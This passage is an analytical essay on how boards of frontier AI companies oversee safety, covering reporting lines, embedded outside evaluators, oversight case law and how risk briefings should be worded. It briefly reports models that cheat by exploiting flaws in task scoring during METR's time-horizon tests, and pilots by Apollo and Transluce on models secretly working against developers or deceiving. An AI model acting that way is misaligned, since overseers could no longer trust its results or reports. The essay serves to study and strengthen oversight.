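### Reports from other staff

A permanent reporting line to the committee makes the safety executive the directors' main source on safety, which is a problem if she is wrong, intimidated or too attached to her own team's work. Channels for other staff to reach the committee give directors a way to discover this.

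California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to give employees who assess or manage the gravest safety risks an anonymous channel for reporting dangers and violations. The company must send monthly updates to the employee who made a report, and must share reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly. It need not share a report with an officer or director who is accused of wrongdoing in it.

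Quarterly sharing is a useful minimum, but a company can launch a model and discover what is wrong with it within three months. Officers receive the same reports as directors, so a junior evaluator who criticises a decision without accusing anyone of wrongdoing should expect the chief executive to read her words. In a small team, he may guess who wrote them.

Anthropic also promises its board quarterly updates in its policy, but it has published less about how it investigates complaints. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, shows Anthropic's written answer in its *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) beside the option for companies whose whistleblowing policy is not public. Anthropic wrote that it expected to share more soon.

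The Future of Life Institute's questions are a good checklist for directors. They cover whether investigators need management's approval to open a case, whether they can investigate senior managers, and whether they can hire outside experts without permission. On deadlines, the more demanding answers require the company to acknowledge a report within 7 days, give an update within 30 and an outcome within 90, and let the employee go to the board if it misses a deadline. If a reporting channel lacks these features, complaints may go to the people they are about.

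Directors will also have to interpret quarters without any reports, which could mean that nothing went wrong or that staff were afraid to write. The European Commission's Code suggests telling these apart with anonymous surveys that ask whether staff know about the channels and feel comfortable raising concerns. A committee could commission such a survey itself and ask for the results by team, provided the teams are large enough to keep the answers anonymous.

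### Objections and replies

Critics of dual reporting worry that a safety executive with two bosses will be loyal to neither. If the chief executive wants to launch on Monday and the committee's chair privately wants more tests, the safety executive has to disappoint one of them. Worse, she might exaggerate dangers to impress the directors who set her pay, since people will remember a disaster she missed but few will learn that a delay was unnecessary.

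The chief executive can direct the safety executive's daily work while the committee judges whether she has been candid and competent. If the two disagree about a launch, the directors and the chief executive can settle it between themselves, using whatever powers the company gives them. To check whether she exaggerates, the committee can ask her to put probabilities on her warnings and later compare them with what happened. Severe accidents are rare, so this takes years to work well, but she can also predict ordinary events, such as whether outside testers will get past a new safeguard within a month.

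A more awkward objection is that the chief executive may stop inviting the safety executive to important meetings. If whatever she hears may reach the directors, colleagues could choose the training data and promise customers a launch date before telling her. She would still have access to the committee, but little to tell it until late in the process.

Formal checkpoints can limit this. Regulation YY requires a bank's senior managers to evaluate the liquidity risk of a significant new product before the bank offers it. An AI company could similarly require the safety executive's written view before it starts a major training run or signs a contract with a delivery date, and require her to report any missed checkpoint. The committee can also agree not to demand early drafts and half-finished results, so that researchers can show her a strange finding without starting a board inquiry. But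 no charter can govern informal conversations, and a chief executive who is determined to exclude her will often succeed. This objection seriously weakens the proposal. It is also a reason to give the committee a say in choosing the chief executive's safety team, because directors who know several of its members are more likely to notice when the safety executive is being excluded.

The committee could also receive too much detail. An unedited assessment of a frontier model can be very long, and directors who receive one every few weeks may stop reading. The chief executive's office at least gives them something short. SVB's 18 risk committee meetings are a warning that directors can spend a great deal of time on risk without learning what they most need to know.

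An unedited report can still include a summary, which the safety executive can write herself, attaching the full assessment for anyone who wants to check it. The list of urgent events should be short enough that directors take each one seriously. If Northmere's list produced 40 alerts a year, the committee would have reason to narrow it, ideally after asking the safety executive which of the 40 she would have reported without a rule.

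A standing reporting line to the committee is most useful at a company where the chief executive has started to leave things out, because the directors may have no other way to discover it. Many good chief executives would probably keep the committee informed voluntarily. At their companies the line would add little burden, since the safety executive would mostly tell the directors what they had already heard.

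## The case for checks from outside the company

Sceptics of both internal arrangements point out that the chief executive, the safety executive and most of the directors all benefit when the company does well. If they all underestimate the same danger, a private session between two of them will not reveal it. These sceptics conclude that someone with no stake in the company must examine the evidence, preferably someone with the power to act on it.

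### What insiders have in common

Directors often owe their seats to the people they oversee, as Meta's directors do to Mark Zuckerberg. Anthropic's trust is only a partial exception, because the founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that the founders' involvement could help preserve the company's mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence. He called relying on five people for such large decisions "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

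Directors of American companies also commonly receive part of their pay in shares, so a long delay can cost them money. A careful company could fix much of this by paying directors in cash and letting outsiders appoint them. Their dependence on the company for information is harder to fix. A director who owns no shares and owes nothing to the founders still learns about a cyber test from the people who ran it. A safety executive with a permanent reporting line to the board gives directors a second source, but she is also an employee and relies on the same tests.

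The public can't easily catch the resulting mistakes. As Ellen Aprill observed, the law does not require these companies to publish much. Someone who suspects that directors approved a release based on a misleading briefing usually won't have the briefing or the minutes.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts part of this argument. According to The Decoder, he has called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate those risks. A government agency could then block or withdraw a model, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft. Anthropic has one of the industry's more elaborate internal structures, so his view that companies need outside checks carries some weight. But unlike voluntary caution at Anthropic, mandatory tests would also slow his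 competitors.

### A model from social media

Meta's Oversight Board is the best-known attempt by a technology company to bind itself to outsiders' decisions. It rules on whether Meta should leave up or take down particular posts and makes broader recommendations. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, two of the Board's members, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), urged frontier AI companies to consider similar bodies.

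Proponents of outside checks argue that an oversight body needs the power to make some binding decisions, and that the company should have to respond publicly even to advice it may reject. Funding should be irrevocable, so that the company cannot cut it off after an unwelcome ruling. Members should serve fixed, staggered terms and be removable only for cause. The body should judge the company against standards that the company cannot change when they become inconvenient, and publish its reasons.

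Yoshino and Lemos write that the Oversight Board has issued more than 200 decisions that bound Meta and more than 300 recommendations. By the Board's own count, Meta has adopted roughly 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. These figures show that a large company can operate under binding outside decisions. They are weaker evidence that it would accept expensive ones, because restoring or removing a post costs Meta almost nothing, while a six-week delay to a major model might cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The Board can mostly only recommend changes to Meta's wider policies, and a company can adopt the cheap recommendations and decline the rest. Yoshino and Lemos concede that the Board is far from perfect, but as members they have a reason to think well of it.

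Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust does badly by their standards. They praise it as innovative but complain that it operates in "near-total opacity". Its one-year terms also fall short, because a trustee who wants another term has some reason to stay agreeable. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee does better on binding power but doesn't publish the reasons for its decisions.

Publishing reasons would probably be the easiest feature to copy. The SSC could wait several months after each formal delay, then explain what worried it and what OpenAI changed, leaving out anything useful to an attacker. Outsiders could then judge whether the two delays Zico Kolter mentioned in court addressed serious problems. The members would also have to write down an argument that a specialist could later criticise, which may improve their decisions even if few people read the published reasons.

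### Slower and less well informed

Defenders of internal oversight reply that outsiders usually know less about a company's systems than employees do and take longer to learn about them. Anyone can read a disputed post and form a view, but a model's danger may depend on its training data, its safeguards and the results of unpublished experiments. If outside testers needed three weeks to learn Northmere's systems, they would use up half of a six-week testing period before they found anything.

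Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) accepts much of this criticism of ordinary outside tests. Apollo, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, notes that outsiders have often seen only the final model, shortly before release. That was too late for the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, which a tester with access only to the model cannot check. Such a tester cannot tell, for example, whether the company's monitoring covers every place where staff use a model.

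Apollo recommends putting evaluators inside the company with access like an employee's. Apollo would be a natural candidate for this work, so it has an interest in the recommendation, but its point about timing is sound. However, evaluators who work in the company's offices, under terms they negotiate with its managers, may start to share some of the insiders' weaknesses. Outside evaluators need enough access to see what is happening and enough independence to report it, and it is hard to increase one without risking the other.

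### The duty of oversight

Courts already provide an outside check, though they act after the damage is done. *In re Caremark* (1996) was a stockholder suit over a health-care company whose payments to doctors had led to about $250 million in fines and reimbursements. The Delaware Court of Chancery said directors must try in good faith to ensure the company has a system for bringing serious problems to their attention. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the principle in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors breach the duty if they make no real attempt to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and consciously fail to monitor it or respond to its warnings.

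*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the complaint, Blue Bell's board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it, and no process requiring managers to report on it. Managers had received warnings of contamination for years. The board's minutes showed that they gave directors some favourable news about food safety but not the alarming reports.

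Blue Bell answered that it had followed food regulations and that managers regularly discussed operations with the board. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled that this was not enough to end the suit at its first stage. Managers had run a safety programme, but the directors had made no effort to find out for themselves how well it worked. An AI company with a large and competent testing team could make the same mistake if nobody has a duty to tell the board what the team finds.

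The Boeing case (2021) in the Court of Chancery concerned a much larger company, whose 737 MAX had crashed twice, killing 346 people. Boeing's audit committee concentrated on financial risk, and no committee was directly responsible for aircraft safety. The board did not regularly discuss safety and had no means of ensuring that employees' safety complaints reached it. Managers gave it occasional reports that focused on production and profit. The directors treated the first crash largely as a public-relations problem and did not properly question management's assurances that the aircraft was safe. The court allowed claims both that the board had lacked a reporting system and that it had ignored a warning. Boeing's directors later settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

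The ruling causes the most difficulty for large companies that oversee AI through a committee with many other duties. An audit committee whose charter mentions major risks may resemble Boeing's. Such a company could argue that it sells many products and that frontier models are less central to it than aircraft are to Boeing, but that argument weakens as AI takes up more of its spending. OpenAI and Anthropic already have dedicated committees, so a stockholder suing Anthropic would probably have to show that directors ignored a warning.

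But the Boeing case also shows that government inspectors who get their facts from the company can be misled, much as directors can. The FAA certified the 737 MAX but delegated much of the work to Boeing's own employees. In a 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about the flight-control software involved in both crashes.

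### What officers owe

In *In re McDonald's* (2023), stockholders accused the company's former head of human resources, David Fairhurst, of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. The Court of Chancery held that officers, like directors, have a duty of oversight, though it is usually limited to the area they run. An officer must try in good faith to gather information about that area and must deal with serious warning signs or report them upward.

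A safety executive who is an officer could therefore breach her duty by knowingly keeping quiet about a severe danger. She can cite that duty if the chief executive wants her to stay silent. But reporting upward can mean telling the chief executive, so the ruling does not give her a regular channel to the committee. It also applies only to officers, and the person who best understands a model's dangers may be a research manager several levels down.

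The court later dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors because they had responded once they learned of the problem. Their response did not have to be perfect. A safety committee that hears a warning, asks for more tests and then approves a release in good faith would be in a similar position, even if the release went badly.

### How hard these cases are to win

The judge in *Caremark* called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff. Stockholders have to show bad faith, which means roughly that directors knew they were not doing their job. It is not enough to show that directors were careless or that their reporting system turned out to be poor. The claim also belongs to the company, so stockholders must first show that the board could not fairly decide whether to sue.

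Stockholders who claim that directors ignored a safety concern have to support the claim with specific facts, usually from the company's records. Since 2025, Delaware has largely limited stockholders' inspection rights to formal documents such as minutes and the materials that directors received. If a safety executive raises an objection in a phone call and nobody records it, stockholders may never learn that the directors knew. Good committee records help the company prove that the committee paid attention, and give stockholders evidence if it did not.

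Courts have also been reluctant to hold directors liable for missing a business risk, as opposed to a breach of the law. In 2009, the Court of Chancery dismissed most of a suit over Citigroup's mortgage losses for this reason. New laws may make frontier AI cases more like Blue Bell's. California's SB 53, for example, requires the largest developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish, so a board that knowingly lets managers ignore the framework may now be tolerating a breach of the law.

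Directors of a public benefit corporation owe the same duty of oversight as other directors. They owe it to the company and its stockholders, so a member of the public harmed by a model cannot sue them for breaching it. Public benefit status may help stockholders show that safety was central to the business, because a company whose charter promises to develop AI for humanity's benefit would struggle to argue that safety was a side issue. The statute also gives directors special protection for decisions that balance competing interests. That protection would not cover a board's failure to ask about a danger, because the board made no decision, though no court appears to have ruled on this for an AI company.

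After the $50 billion accident in the earlier example, stockholders suing on Northmere's behalf could seek at most the $5 billion that the company itself lost. Even if they won, the money would go to Northmere rather than to others harmed by the accident. The threat of such a suit gives directors a good reason to set up a reporting system and respond to its warnings. It gives them much less reason to doubt a reassuring briefing, because directors whom managers have misled are rarely acting in bad faith.

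### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking. Each would have an internal team to check those controls and an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work.

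The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's last commitment, under which each company will designate an independent board committee to "oversee and receive reports from" the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors. The committee must also ensure that the company fixes any problems they find. If a company follows this literally, its directors will hear from the outside auditor and from safety staff without relying on the chief executive's summary. The accord thus combines an outside check with a limited version of the standing reporting line to the board that advocates of dual reporting want.

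The accord is short on detail. It doesn't cover private sessions, who may edit a report, or whether the committee chooses the auditor, and it doesn't define "independent". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing, so two companies could both report a clean audit after very different checks.

Officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company agreed to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim to" have its committee meet by then to review compliance. A company without a suitable committee could therefore hire the auditor a month before the directors who will rely on it have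 met. Management would then probably choose the auditor and negotiate the terms, so directors at such a company would do well to reserve the right to replace the auditor.

Breaking the accord carries no penalty, but the accord could still have legal effects. Once an auditor's warning has reached a committee, the directors cannot claim that they didn't know, and the duty of oversight forbids them from consciously ignoring it. A director who understands this might prefer a vague report. The committee can reduce that temptation by asking the auditor to state in writing which controls failed and how serious each failure was.

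### State laws

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. State officials can then follow up with questions that directors had not thought to ask. But the company's own staff will write the reports, so they will not be independent findings.

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that every frontier developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of its tests and risk reports. The company presented this as going beyond what California and New York then required. Illinois's SB 315, which Anthropic backed, provides for outside audits. California's 2026 auditor law is part of the same shift towards checks by people the developer does not employ.

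How much an audit law helps directors depends on who hires the auditor and who sees the first draft of the report. A chief executive who does both can choose a lenient auditor or dispute an unwelcome finding before the committee hears of it. American financial auditing has a better arrangement under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires a listed company's audit committee to appoint, pay and oversee the outside auditor, who reports directly to the committee. The auditor must also tell the committee which alternative accounting treatments were discussed with managers and which one the auditor preferred.

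Anthropic has to follow these rules for its accounts now that its shares are listed, and its directors could voluntarily apply them to safety audits. The most useful rule to adapt would be the one on alternative treatments. An AI auditor would tell the committee where managers had chosen an easier test or a more hopeful interpretation, and what difference the choice made. But AI evaluators are still developing the kind of shared standards that accountants use to judge such choices.

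### Evaluators inside the building

Amodei promised in September to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic began first. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 15 October, announced access for METR, which had already reviewed several of the company's Risk Reports. Anthropic said evaluators need expertise and independence, and should hold no equity in the company they assess.

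Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic says it can't veto their findings, though it can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

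Other evaluators have weaker rights than METR, which is in the highest of three access tiers that Anthropic is creating. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish, while those in the second get more information and can publish without approval. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. A director who hears that Anthropic "works with outside evaluators" therefore learns little unless she also knows which tier of evaluator produced a finding.

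METR's published reports let directors read an assessment that no Anthropic manager has summarised, even if some passages are missing. But a public report may arrive too late to inform a release decision, and the terms Anthropic has announced concern publication more than private advice to the board.

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs says that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and would spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents. Krell works for a security vendor and was commenting on an arrangement one day old, but his comparison with bank examiners is fair, since large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. A small team can investigate a few questions well, so directors should ask which questions it had no time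 for.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. It announced four assessors, who will study the alignment of its models and the safeguards around them during training and internal use:

- Apollo Research has six people working inside OpenAI for four months on whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice.
- METR is running two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions.
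- Transluce has six weeks to examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promises its conclusions to both the company and the public.
- Goodfire is studying the inner workings of models during training. ITPro reports that its "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish.

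Goodfire's work resembles specialist consulting more than an audit, though it may well make the models safer. The other three are closer to the independent check that sceptics have in mind.

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo negotiated the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work with OpenAI. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential material, including evidence for a conclusion, but cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. Readers would then know that something was missing but not what it was, and a dissenting engineer's account could go unpublished because Apollo had no second source.

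Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the pilots do not meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access. He thought they plausibly satisfy the White House accord. He seems right on both points because the assessors get access chosen for particular questions. Two of the pilots also end within months, whereas Amodei had promised permanent access. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it may go further.

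The companies still choose their evaluators, and there are few to choose from. METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI. An evaluator who offends one company risks losing access there and worrying the other. CNA relays a Reuters report that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared trade secrets would leak, although Anthropic became more open as talks went on.

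Trade secrets are a much weaker reason to keep findings from directors than from the public, because directors already have a duty of confidentiality and often a right to see the material. A board committee could ask METR or Apollo for the unredacted report on the day management receives it, and for a private meeting about anything employees said that the evaluators could not publish. This would give directors an outside source of information before a release. The evaluators would benefit too, because their findings would reach people who can act on them.

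### A standards body without a government

The accord lets each company decide what a good audit is. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a body that could set a common standard, and OpenAI confirmed the work in September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). It is provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

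*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a plan modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The new body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. Certification might help non-specialist directors a good deal, because they could hire an auditor without judging the auditor's technical skill themselves.

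But the comparison with FINRA makes the plan look stronger than it is. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them and is supervised by a federal agency. The companies had wanted federal oversight too, but Stan reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The AI body's enforcement powers are still undefined. Membership is also uncertain, and Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

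The candidates for its posts show how small the field is. Li Jia (2026), relaying The Information's report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, writes that the possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's SSC. Some of those listed had not yet been approached. Both are well qualified, but the body they would advise certifies METR's competitors and sets standards for OpenAI, which Christiano helps oversee.

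The working group had not decided whether the authority would test models itself. If it does, it will have to decide who receives the results. Sending them only to the company's safety team would be convenient and protect confidential details, but directors would again depend on managers to pass the results on. The founding companies could avoid this by requiring in the membership rules that every failed test be reported to the member's board safety committee and chief executive at the same time.

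## What a safety briefing must tell a non-specialist director

An evaluator's finding may reach the committee through the safety executive, the chief executive or an outside auditor. Most directors will read it in a few pages of text or slides shortly before a meeting, and they will have to act on it even though they cannot repeat the tests. A true finding can still mislead them if the author words it badly.

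### Working back from the decision

A director who receives a paper about a release can approve the release, delay it, attach conditions, or ask for more information. The paper should tell her enough to choose among these options. A benchmark score, for example, helps her only if she knows what the company would have done differently if the score had been higher or lower.

Before approving, the director has to know what harm she is accepting and who would suffer it. "Elevated cyber risk" could mean a nuisance for customers of the invented company Northmere, or a week without working computers at hospitals that have never dealt with the company. She also needs to know how many tests the evaluators ran, on which version of the model, for how long, and how the tests could mislead her. Evaluators usually know the weaknesses of their tests, but they may not mention them in a short paper unless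 someone asks.

If a director wants to attach conditions, she has to know which safeguards are meant to prevent the harm, and what protection remains if one fails. Suppose Northmere has two filters that each miss one dangerous request in 100. One dangerous request in 10,000 gets past both if they fail independently, but if both rely on the same underlying classifier (a program that sorts requests into safe and dangerous), the second filter could add almost nothing, and close to one in 100 could get past both.

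A safeguard may also be off without anyone noticing. Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its models from helping people build biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Contractors are presumably less likely than the general public to want such a weapon, so the harm may have been slight, and Anthropic disclosed the problem itself. But anyone who told directors during those eleven months that the classifiers covered all use would have been wrong in good faith. A briefing should therefore say when someone last checked that each safeguard was working.

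Delaying a release for six more weeks of testing is justified only if some result could change the recommendation. Northmere's safety executive might write, before the test, that she would oppose the release if outside testers got past the cyber safeguards in under ten hours. Her colleagues would then find it harder to explain the result away.

Delaying a release is also more valuable when the company cannot undo it. Northmere can cut off access to a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall published or stolen model weights. It also cannot take back instructions for making a pathogen once a user has them.

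Finally, a director needs to know who disagrees with the company's assessment, because otherwise she may see no reason to ask for more. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic judged that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026), which reviewed that section with access to unpublished material, concluded in May that the report did not adequately support the judgment, and pointed to significant problems with its analytical rigour. METR was criticising the argument, not finding that the risk was high.

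### How wording moves a decision

The way facts are described often changes what people choose. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When one programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble with the same average result. Only 22% chose it when it was described as letting 400 people die. Expertise doesn't seem to offer much protection. McNeil and colleagues (1982) found that physicians, like patients, were more attracted to lung cancer surgery when they read survival rates rather than death rates.

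At Northmere, "our safeguards blocked 98% of attacks" and "two attacks in every 100 succeeded" describe the same test, and a board paper could easily include both sentences. Including both descriptions is harder when they involve different comparisons or different burdens of proof, as they often do in AI safety.

### Absolute and marginal risk

Suppose five companies have models that could each help an attacker shut down a hospital, and the chance of such an attack this year is 5%. If Northmere, one of the five, withdrew its model, the chance might fall only to 4.9%, because an attacker could use another company's model. Northmere's marginal risk is 0.1 percentage points, so its executives can truthfully tell directors that the release makes little difference. The other four companies can tell their directors the same thing, and all five boards may approve their releases while the 5% risk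 remains.

The marginal figure still matters to a director because, if a delay at Northmere would protect hardly anyone, she might do more good by approving the release and pressing for rules that bind all five companies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) rests on similar reasoning.

But marginal risk is easier to understate, because a company often has to guess at its competitors' models and safeguards. GovAI pointed out that if Anthropic had kept its old promise to pause and relied on the exception for competitors' behaviour, it would have had an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. A briefing should give both figures and explain how the company knows what its competitors' models can do. If most of the reassurance comes from the comparison with competitors, the briefing should state this in its first paragraph.

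### "Not crossed" and "cannot rule out"

"The model has not crossed the threshold" may mean only that nobody has shown that it has. In that case, the company could just as honestly say that it "cannot rule out" that the model has crossed the threshold. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) noted that OpenAI used this more cautious wording about Astra's critical cyber capabilities in August 2026. The two statements place the burden of proof differently, and a director who hears the first may not realise that the evidence would also support the second.

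A company can go a long time without being able to argue well that a risk is low or convince others that it is high. Holden Karnofsky, who advised Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and led the 2026 rewrite of the company's policy, calls this a "grey zone" in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its protections against biological and chemical misuse because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after work that included a randomised controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

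The tests can also stop being informative as models improve. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic was less confident about an unreleased model's risks than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in capability. If a model gets full marks on the hardest available test, a more capable model can't score higher. A director should therefore ask whether "no change since the last report" means that the model hasn't changed or that the test can't measure the change.

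Karnofsky also describes how strict commitments can put pressure on the people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under Anthropic's old policy, a model that crossed certain lines would have required protection against government-backed attackers. He saw no plausible way to achieve this within about two years without pausing or nearly pausing development, potentially for years. Declaring that a model had crossed a line could therefore have greatly damaged the company, with little public benefit that he could see. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions.

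Karnofsky has a reason to describe the old policy unfavourably, since he spent about a year pushing to replace it. But he worked on these assessments himself, and admitting to such pressure is awkward for a company's employee. His account is good evidence that the pressure existed but much weaker evidence that nobody gave in to it, because the people who felt it are poorly placed to judge whether it affected them.

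He concludes that reports will be more honest if an unwelcome finding does not automatically trigger a severe consequence. This is probably right, but he also credits the old commitments with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with weapons, because staff across the company knew they had to meet a public goal. A company could keep some of that pressure by making a crossed threshold trigger a vote of the board safety committee instead of an automatic pause. The evaluators would then decide only what the evidence showed, and the directors would decide how to respond. Directors at a company that still has automatic consequences should ask the evaluators how much a different finding would have cost the company, and be more suspicious of a narrow "not crossed" if the cost would have been as large as a year's revenue.

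### Words and numbers

In reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, "very likely" means a probability above 90%, and "very unlikely" means one below 10%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por asked 223 people to read sentences from the reports and estimate the intended probabilities. Their estimates were closer to 50% than the panel intended and varied widely, partly in line with their views on climate change. When the researchers printed the numerical range beside the word, estimates moved closer to the intended meaning, whatever the readers' views. Budescu and colleagues (2014) found the same pattern in 25 samples from 24 countries.

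Cautious authors may worry too much that numbers will alarm people. On average, readers of "very unlikely" imagined a higher probability than the panel meant, so a number might have reassured them. A bigger problem for a committee is that readers interpret the same phrase differently. Two directors might approve a release because the risk is "very low", with one taking that to mean 1 in 50 and the other 1 in 100,000, and the discussion may never reveal the difference.

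Anthropic's assessments rely heavily on such words. The summary table in its February 2026 report on sabotage by its models ends with the verdict "Very low but not negligible", and a 2025 pilot report by the company used almost the same phrase. In August the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". A director can see from these words that the rating went up, but not whether the risk doubled or grew a hundredfold. If the author doesn't know either, a wide range, such as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100", would at least show how uncertain she is.

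A number can also depend on choices that a briefing leaves out. In June 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The model sometimes cheated, which can mean exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the work. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures, over 270 hours if it counted them as successes, and 71 hours under an intermediate treatment. METR did not consider the figures robust.

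A director told only "11.3 hours" would picture a model that can do about a day and a half of skilled work unaided, while one told "270 hours" would picture nearly seven working weeks. Both figures come from the same tests, and the lower one counts cheating as failure. A company that wanted to launch could report only the lower figure without lying, because a model that cheats hasn't done the task. But a safety committee should care about the cheating at least as much as the time horizon, because a model that finds its way around a scoring system may also find its way around a safeguard. An adequate briefing would include all three figures, the reason they differ and a few examples of what the model did.

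### Red, amber and green

Many companies summarise risks in a matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side, severity on the other, and each cell coloured red, amber or green. Directors like matrices because they show at a glance where to spend time. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox examined their mathematics and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare less than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Risks of very different size can get the same colour, and sometimes the smaller risk gets the worse colour.

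Northmere might put any risk with a probability above 10% in its "likely" row and any below 1% in its "rare" row, and call all damage above $1 billion "severe". A likely and severe risk is red, while a rare and severe one is amber. Now take two risks:

| Risk | Chance | Damage | Expected damage | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers lose data | 11% | $1.1 billion | $121 million | Red |
| Attack on hospitals | 0.9% | $50 billion | $450 million | Amber |

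The expected damage from the attack on hospitals is nearly four times that from the lost data, but the directors will spend the meeting on the lost data. The matrix fails because its top severity band has no upper limit, so damage of $1.1 billion gets the same rating as damage of $50 billion.

Cox found that decisions based on risk matrices could be worse than random when the more frequent hazards are also the less severe ones. AI companies often face this pattern, since their models make small mistakes every day and might, very rarely, contribute to a catastrophe. Finer bands would help a little, but it would be better to give the committee a short list of risks, each with a probability range and a damage range, and to keep colours for matters such as whether a safeguard is behind schedule.

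### The Columbia slides

In January 2003, insulating foam struck the left wing of the space shuttle *Columbia* during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers assessed the possible damage and presented their findings to managers on slides. The title of one slide suggested that the test data erred on the side of caution. Near the bottom, in smaller type, the engineers noted that the foam had a volume of about 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 cubic inches in the tests. The test pieces were about 640 times smaller, so the tests gave little assurance about the strike. *Columbia* broke up on re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

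The most important fact was on that slide, but the layout made it look like a detail. The *Columbia* Accident Investigation Board (2003) thought a senior manager could easily read the slide without realising that lives were at stake. The board also criticised NASA's habit of using slides in place of technical papers, and described how explanations and supporting information disappeared as analysis moved up the hierarchy. A better slide might not have saved the crew, because managers also failed to pursue requests for images of the wing, and it is unclear what they could have done about a hole.

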